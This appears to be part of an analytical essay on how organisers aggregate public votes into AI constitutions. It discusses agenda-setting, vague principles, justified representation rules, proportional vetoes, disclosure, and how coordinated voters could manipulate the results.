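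In *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, Posner objects that Schwartzberg herself accepts some bias towards the status quo so that people can plan their lives. Her alternative, which includes requiring two majority votes separated by time, also makes change harder. His criticism is fair, and an organiser could reasonably require more than 51% support before changing how a widely used chatbot behaves. But people's need to plan is a reason to protect policies they rely on, and it has little force for policies they have never heard of.

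### When the developer makes the proposal

A developer can also write a policy itself and ask the public to approve it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied this kind of vote in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. An agenda setter, such as a school superintendent who wants a large budget, makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If voters reject it, a fallback applies, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. Voters compare the proposal with the fallback, not with the budget they would most like, so a worse fallback lets the setter get a larger budget approved.

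Suppose a developer wants a warning on all ten of every ten medical answers, while the median participant wants four. Everyone prefers whichever number is closer to their own, and people who are indifferent vote yes. Under majority rule, the most the developer can get approved is twice the median minus the fallback:

| Warnings if the proposal fails | Most the developer can get approved |
|---|---|
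| 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 0 | 8 |

If the fallback is zero warnings, a majority accepts eight, even though the median participant wants four, because eight and zero are equally far from four.

A developer usually sets its own fallback, whereas Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law sets it. If a developer's chatbot already puts warnings on all ten answers, the developer can keep them by proposing nothing.

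A higher threshold hurts the developer when it needs votes to pass its policy, but helps when it already has the policy it wants and the public needs votes to change it. Suppose a quarter of participants want fewer than two warnings and the rest want at least two. If the developer needs 75% approval and the fallback is zero warnings, the most it can get is four warnings instead of eight.

School budgets in Oregon provide some evidence for the model. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected the budget often fell back to zero or very low spending. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this change sharply limited the setter's ability to win approval for relatively large budgets.

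The original model covers a single vote in which the setter knows what voters want. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) extends it to a series of proposals, which the setter adjusts after each vote. In many cases with a wide range of possible policies, the setter then gets her favourite outcome whatever the fallback was. A fair fallback therefore offers less protection if a developer can keep proposing new drafts.

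The fallback also affects how to interpret a vote on a finished policy. In the project by Konya and colleagues, 75% of people supported the whole medical policy for AI assistants. Some may have thought it was a good policy, and others may have thought it was better than having none.

### Principles that leave the choice open

A broadly worded statement can also pass and leave its subject undecided. The public constitution includes instructions to choose the response with the "most good qualities", the "most worthwhile" response and the "most acceptable" one. Most people would agree with these principles, but the principles give the model little guidance.

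A user might ask whether the voting age should be 16. One answer sets out the arguments without choosing a side, and another argues for 16. Two raters who have to pick the "most acceptable" answer can both follow that principle and still choose differently. The first picks the balanced answer because she thinks a chatbot used by millions shouldn't take sides. The second picks the answer that argues for 16 because he thinks it's evasive not to answer a direct question.

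In Constitutional AI, a model applies the principles, and its earlier training shapes what it treats as "acceptable". A vague principle can therefore leave as much to the developer as no principle at all. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a high-level principle but disagree about how to apply it. They suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour, or asking them to judge particular cases.

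More specific principles can still conflict. One is to reflect all sides of a situation, another is to prefer facts to opinion, and a third is to avoid expanding on conspiracy theories. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model answered firmly that it wasn't. When asked whether climate change is real, it first said that it doesn't make judgements about this, then reported that the scientific consensus overwhelmingly indicates that it is. Both answers are consistent with the evidence, but the second puts more emphasis on neutrality. Participants had approved both balance and accuracy, but the process didn't establish which should come first.

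### Is agreement bought with vagueness?

Broad principles may pass because each side can read its own meaning into them. If so, a rule that rewards agreement across groups would tend to select vague statements. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on four Polis conversations.

They measure ambiguity by how much people disagree about what a text means in particular cases. Each rater says whether the text permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A rater who thinks the text permits the case and doesn't prohibit it counts as 1, and one who thinks the reverse counts as 0. Any other combination counts as one half, for example when the text doesn't seem to address the case. If x is the average over all raters, then:

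ambiguity for one case = 4 × x × (1 − x)

The score is 0 if every rater gives the same clear verdict, 0.36 if the average verdict is 0.9, and 1 if the average verdict is 0.5. A score of 1 can mean that the raters split evenly or that each was unsure. Dong and colleagues measure the ambiguity of the text by averaging the scores over all the cases, and they call the result its DELTA score.

Dong and colleagues used language models because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive. GPT-5 wrote the cases and invented the raters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the cases in those raters' roles. To check the method, they also asked people to apply 20 university speech policies to 20 real controversies. The simulated scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human scores, where 1 would mean both ranked the policies in the same order. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each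 policy was worked much less well.

One of the four conversations was Taiwan's 2015 discussion of Uber. The other three, on consumption, housing and energy, came from Austria's 2022 citizens' assembly on climate. Dong and colleagues compared each statement's ambiguity with its max-min agreement across two opinion groups. They used only statements to which at least 20% of each group had responded, which left 63 to 133 per conversation.

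Dong and colleagues found no significant link between ambiguity and bridging in any of the conversations. When they repeated the analysis using rank correlations and different minimum response rates, no conversation showed a stable positive link. More ambiguous statements tended to bridge slightly less well in the energy conversation, but they treat this as suggestive because it appeared in only one of the four conversations.

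The Habermas Machine experiment in the UK produced similar results. As the group statements became more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more slightly agreed or were neutral, while disagreement changed little. Vague wording seems to have weakened support without winning over opponents.

These results are inconclusive for AI principles. None of the Polis statements concerned AI, and all of them were machine translations from Chinese or German. The study is observational and doesn't account for differences such as statement length. Dong and colleagues left out passes when they calculated agreement, whereas group-aware consensus counts them against a statement. They also didn't examine what happens when an organiser's staff merge and reword statements after the vote.

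Even so, the study suggests that an organiser may not have to accept vague principles to get agreement. The public constitution itself includes specific principles, such as those on self-harm and access for people with disabilities. The vague ones may have passed simply because hardly anyone objects to good qualities.

Vagueness is still a problem after the vote, whether or not it helped a statement pass. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Clifford and colleagues in which different systems applying the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time. If they were choosing between two answers, they would have agreed about half the time by guessing.

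### The case for leaving contested matters out

Some questions may not belong in a constitution. If 55% of people want a chatbot to favour one side of a moral dispute, making that a principle would present their view to everyone who asks, including the other 45%. A chatbot that sets out the arguments lets users make up their own minds. It also doesn't have to change its position every time a slim majority shifts.

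The participants in Anthropic's experiment seem to have wanted something like this, since they supported statements that the AI should be unbiased "regardless of topic" and should give balanced information.

A model can still answer questions about a subject its constitution doesn't cover, and its answers may reflect one side's assumptions, learned from its training text. An organiser who wants even-handedness needs a principle that requires it. Someone must also decide which questions count as contested, because balance is reasonable on the voting age but would mislead people about whether the moon landing happened.

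Even-handedness also works better for opinions than for actions. A chatbot can describe both sides of an argument about campaign finance, but if a user asks for a campaign leaflet, it either writes one or doesn't. Refusing all such requests treats the parties alike, but it is also what supporters of the second rule in the earlier example asked for, so the developer can't present refusal as neutral when that rule failed the vote.

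When no statement passes, whether the outcome is the public's decision depends on what participants were choosing between. If they approve a principle that the chatbot should not take sides on disputed political questions, its reticence on those questions is their decision. Keeping the existing policy is also their decision if the organiser shows it to them and explains that it will stay unless an alternative reaches 75%, and they vote to accept that arrangement. If they vote on two alternatives without seeing the policy that will apply if both fail, the decision is the developer's. If they approve a broad principle, responsibility is shared, because participants chose that the answer should be "acceptable" and the developer's training largely determined which answers count as acceptable.

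## What would limit the organiser's power over the result?

An organiser has the most freedom when it can defend almost any list as fair. A rule with a mathematical guarantee takes away some of that freedom by ruling out certain lists, whatever the votes are. Publishing the method, or letting participants choose it, still leaves room for bias but gives other people a way to notice and object.

### Stronger versions of justified representation

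*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) introduced justified representation (JR) and proved that at least one list always satisfies it. But JR is a weak requirement. In the five-statement example, a list of four that includes S1 (say when unsure) satisfies JR even if everyone in group B rejects the other three statements.

Revel and colleagues concede that a list could satisfy JR even if most people approve of nothing on it, because JR counts a whole group as represented if one member is satisfied. They cite research in which the usual algorithms for finding JR lists didn't produce such results. But an organiser that promises only to satisfy JR isn't bound to use one of those algorithms.

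Aziz and colleagues also proposed a stricter standard, extended justified representation (EJR). If a group is large enough to deserve four places and its members all approve the same four statements, at least one member must approve four statements on the list. Proportional approval voting (PAV) always meets this standard. Under PAV, the first statement on the list that a person approves adds 1 point, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and the organiser picks the list with the most points. In the earlier example, where 60 people want one set of ten items and 40 want another, a seventh item for the majority would add about 8.6 points (60/7), while a fourth for the minority would add 10 (40/4). PAV therefore splits the ten places six to four. This list collects fewer approvals than the majority's ten items would. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues study this conflict between representation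 and total approvals in *The Price of Justified Representation* (2021).

PAV does much less for a minority that already approves of most of the list. Suppose all 1,000 participants approve 70 principles about honesty and respect, and one place is left. A demand that only 80 blind participants support would add 80/71, or about 1.1 points, while another bland principle with 900 supporters would add 12.7. Under PAV, the 80 count as well represented because they approve of the 70 principles, although none of those concerns blindness.

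Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) met this problem in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* when they tested proportional rules on Polis data. They removed every comment that more than 60% of participants approved, because such comments made the guarantees trivial, and they suggest that organisers might do the same. In Anthropic's experiment, this filter would have removed every statement that met the cut-off. An organiser could instead use a bridging rule to fill most places and reserve some for a proportional selection from the contested statements, but would still have to decide how many to reserve.

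### Balanced justified representation

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a standard that prevents one popular statement from representing everybody. The standard, balanced justified representation (BJR), divides the participants evenly among the statements on the list. The list fails if every even division leaves a group that is large enough to deserve a place and whose members all approve the same statement but are all assigned ones they reject. The full definition uses ratings instead of approvals.

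Suppose a list of eight statements contains S1 and seven that only people in group A approve. A group then needs 125 members to have a claim, so the list still satisfies JR. Under BJR, S1 can stand for only 125 people. In group B, 285 people approve S4 (no jokes about religion), and at least 160 of them must receive a statement they reject, so the list fails BJR. On a list of four, S1 could stand for 250 of the 285, and the remaining 35 would be too few to have a claim.

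Fish and colleagues assume that each statement expresses a person's entire view of a topic, so one well-matched statement is enough to represent her. They argue that if each statement covered only part of a view and represented people only a little, the result would be a vague and inoffensive list. But each principle in a constitution does cover only part of a view, and the model is supposed to follow all of them, so a participant who loves one principle is still subject to the other 74.

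Fish and colleagues designed BJR for summarising opinions, with a language model writing the statements. To choose five statements for 100 people, their method looks for a statement that 20 people would all rate highly, judging it by the lowest of the 20 ratings. It adds the statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among the other 80. They proved that the list satisfies BJR against every statement anyone could write, provided the model finds the best statement each time and predicts people's ratings perfectly.

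Real models make mistakes, and GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Even so, the method did well in a pilot on abortion policy, a far more divisive subject than most chatbot behaviour. The researchers produced five statements from the opinions of 100 US residents, then matched a new sample of 100 people to the statements in equal groups. In the new sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well", the midpoint of the rating scale.

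*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extended the guarantee to models that make errors. If predicted ratings can be wrong by β levels and a generated statement can fall δ levels short of the best one, the guarantee weakens by 2β + δ levels. Two errors of one level each could therefore weaken it by three levels, which is a lot on a seven-point scale. The paper also allows statements to use different amounts of a fixed budget, such as a limit on total length. A statement that uses a tenth of the budget must then represent about a tenth of the people.

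These guarantees limit the organiser's choice of statements but make the result depend on the model. If the organiser is an AI developer, its own model could write the principles and predict who would support them.

### Guarantees when most votes are missing

In Taiwan's Polis conversation about ride-sharing, participants voted on an average of 10.57 of 197 comments. Halpern and colleagues show why such incomplete voting makes justified representation (JR) hard to guarantee. Suppose a list has room for two of three statements. Half the participants approve only the first statement, and the other half approve only the second and third. To satisfy JR, the list must include the first. But if nobody votes on more than one statement, the organiser sees only that each has 50% support and can't tell which one must be included. Choosing two at random leaves out the first statement a third of the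 time.

To steer the result, the organiser needs to know which statements the same people approve. If the votes in Anthropic's experiment had been spread evenly, about 19 people would have voted on both statements in any given pair, and only two or three on all three statements in any given set of three.

If an organiser decides in advance which statements each participant will see, the number of participants needed for JR can grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements, so that doubling the statements multiplies the requirement by 2,048. Halpern and colleagues propose using earlier votes to decide what to show next. Their method keeps a provisional list of statements, shows it to new participants along with some alternatives, and swaps in an alternative when this raises the PAV score. The number of participants required grows only slightly faster than the number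 of statements, though much faster with the length of the list.

The method also requires each participant to vote on more statements than the list will contain. A constitution of 75 principles would require at least 76 votes from each participant, twice the average in Anthropic's experiment.

Halpern and colleagues simulated lists of five, seven and ten comments using 13 Polis datasets, with 20 votes per participant and predictions for votes that people hadn't cast. They checked the lists with a test that guarantees EJR if a list passes, though a list that fails may still satisfy EJR. An improved version of their method passed in 83% of cases. Counting approvals failed in 38% of cases, even with every vote available.

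They also combined votes from two Reddit forums, one mostly left-wing and one conservative. When they selected the ten comments with the most approvals, about a quarter of voters had approved at most one of them. A version of proportional approval voting (PAV) reduced that share to less than a tenth, but fewer voters had approved seven or more of the selected comments.

To get these guarantees, the organiser must control which statements people see. It must also set a deadline for submissions, because the guarantees may not cover statements that arrive too late to collect enough votes. To check that the organiser followed the method, an outsider would need the votes and a record of what the software showed each participant.

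### A veto in proportion to size

Some processes have to produce a single text, so they can't give each group its own place. For these, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the economist Hervé Moulin's proportional veto core. A group with 30% of the participants can block a text if all its members prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. The core contains every text that no group can block.

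In the example of nine voters and three drafts on medical symptoms, five voters (56%) rank A (diagnose) last. They can block A if they prefer more than 44% of the drafts to it, and they prefer two of the three. The other four rank C (decline) last and can block it by the same rule. Nobody can block B (list possible causes), so B is the only draft in the core. Every possible group has a veto in proportion to its size, so this test, unlike a bridging score, doesn't depend on how the organiser divides people into groups.

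Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people. GPT-5-mini played 100 characters, wrote a statement for each on six political topics, and ranked the statements from each character's point of view. Voting rules then had to pick a winner after seeing only 20 characters and 20 statements. The score is the extra margin that blocking would have to require before no group could block the winner, so lower is better. These are the average scores on abortion:

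| How the winner was chosen | All characters | Conservative characters only |
|---|---|---|
| A rule based on vetoes | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 | – |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | – |
| Random choice | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |
| GPT statement, knowing only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |

A rule based on vetoes naturally does best on a test of vetoes, so the last row is more informative. A model that knew nothing about the participants wrote a reasonable compromise for the mixed population, but did worse than a random choice when everyone was conservative. An organiser therefore can't assume that what a language model presents as common ground is common ground for the participants.

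The organiser can still influence the core by choosing the alternatives. Suppose a language model writes a version of draft A eight times out of ten, and B and C once each. The four voters who prefer A now prefer 80% of the drafts to B, so they can block B. The five who rank A last prefer only 20% of the drafts to A, so they can't block A. The core then contains only A, even though no voter's preferences have changed. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the alternatives must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

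### Can one model follow opposed principles?

A proportional list might include both S2 (answer every lawful question), which group A supports, and S4 (no jokes about religion), which group B supports. These conflict when a user asks for a joke about religion. Opponents on a committee can argue with each other, but the chatbot has to either tell the joke or decline.

One way to limit the organiser's power is to let users choose among several models, or among several constitutions for one model. The Collective Intelligence Project's Community Models applied different constitutions without retraining the chatbot. Letting users choose works best when a response affects only the person who asked for it. It does little for people who object to material that others generate and publish. The developer also has to choose a default, and many users may never change it.

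Presenting both sides doesn't help when the user wants the chatbot to write something, such as a campaign leaflet, rather than discuss an issue. A conditional principle may work better, such as "The AI should joke about religion only if the user asks, and should not mock believers." Some people in both groups might accept this. But nobody voted for the condition, so the organiser would have to put the new wording to a vote. Otherwise its staff would be settling the dispute themselves, and the guarantee would cover only the principles they had replaced.

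### Publishing the rule, the votes and the near-misses

Disclosure can limit an organiser's discretion under any rule. An organiser can fix the rule in advance, publish the vote matrix, report which results change under other rules, and list the statements that narrowly failed or divided people. AI projects have done some of this:

| Measure | What it makes harder | How far projects have gone |
|---|---|---|
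| Publish the full rule before voting | Choosing a formula or cut-off to suit the result | Anthropic agreed moderation criteria in advance but didn't tell participants the formula or cut-off |
| Publish the vote matrix | Misreporting support | Anthropic released its votes and code |
| Report results under other rules | Presenting one defensible list as the only one | Anthropic's researchers recommended such tests for future work |
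| Publish near-misses and dissent | Passing off silence as agreement | Anthropic's researchers gave examples of statements that failed, and the Remesh team reported support for each policy clause |

X publishes both the ratings and the scoring rules for Community Notes. Outsiders have used this data to refit the scoring model and show that it does not capture a second kind of disagreement. No AI project appears to have announced its complete scoring rule and cut-off before voting, or to have published the lists of principles that its votes would produce under several rules.

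Such a comparison could be short. In the five-statement example with three places, the main rules disagree only about the last place. The organiser could adopt S1 and S5, then ask participants to choose between S2 and S3. It would need to defend its choice of rule for only one of the three principles.

Disclosure has limits. An organiser can pick alternative rules that give the same result as its own, so an outsider should choose some of them. In a small community, publishing the vote matrix may also identify participants, even without names, to someone who knows how they feel about a few unusual statements. In such cases, an independent auditor could check the full data while the public sees only totals.

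According to Revel and Pénigaud, making these choices explicit also lets people question and revise design decisions that have become fixed by habit. For example, Anthropic stopped at 95 ideas to match an existing document. If later projects copied that number without the explanation, participants might take it for a considered standard.

### Letting participants choose the rule

One proposal for settling how participants should vote on the rule is to look for a rule that would choose itself. Koray (2000) studied such rules in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, assuming that people rank rules by the results they would produce. Among rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimous preferences, only dictatorship chooses itself whatever people want and whatever the rival rules are.

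With the nine voters, plurality selects draft A, a run-off selects C and pairwise comparison selects B, so each person ranks the three rules in the same order as the drafts those rules select. A plurality vote on the rules selects plurality, a run-off selects the run-off and pairwise comparison selects pairwise comparison, so the test doesn't help the group decide.

The result also depends on which rules the organiser offers. If the only options are plurality and pairwise comparison, five of the nine prefer pairwise comparison, so a plurality vote on the rules no longer selects plurality. An organiser who wanted plurality would therefore have a reason to keep the run-off as an option.

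Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a voting rule self-stable if no other rule could replace it in a vote held under the existing rule. A self-stable rule may still lack public support. If a 75% threshold is already in force and 60% of participants would prefer a simple majority, the threshold survives because changing it takes 75%.

An organiser can let participants choose among a few rules before they see any statements. Participants would then find it harder to predict which rule favours their own views, so they would have more reason to judge the rules on fairness. The organiser would have to explain the options neutrally, and participants could propose another rule or argue against those on offer.

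### Exploiting a known rule

Organised groups can also use a public rule to work out how to manipulate the result. In the five-statement example, suppose newcomers join the conversation and vote like group B on everything except one target statement. With a group-aware consensus cut-off of 0.723, ignoring the small-sample correction, 37 newcomers could remove S1 by disagreeing with it, even though it started with 90% support in both groups. It would take 705 to get S2 onto the list by agreeing with it. Under an 85% approval threshold, it would take 59 newcomers to remove S1 and 834 to add S2.

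Blocking is therefore much easier than promoting under either rule, and easiest under the bridging rule, provided the software puts the newcomers in the smaller group. They can make this more likely by finding out which statements divide the groups and copying B's votes on them.

A coordinated group could also arrive first and influence which statements get attention if the method uses early votes to decide what later participants see. Halpern and colleagues note that choosing the statements in advance avoids this, but that approach needs impractically many participants. Their guarantee assumes that participants arrive at random, and organised voters don't.

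The Telegram campaign against a note on Community Notes is suggestive evidence of such manipulation, but it wasn't a controlled test. A controlled test on Polis could add simulated coordinated voters to a published vote matrix and count how many it takes to change the list. Anthropic's data would suit this because anyone can recalculate the groups and scores from it.

Recruiting a random sample is the most direct protection, because an organised group can't simply send its members. In an open conversation, the organiser could give the complete rule to an independent body before voting and publish it afterwards. This would stop the organiser from changing the rule after seeing the votes and make it harder for participants to exploit the cut-off. But participants couldn't object to a rule they hadn't seen, so the independent body would need the power to reject it on their behalf.
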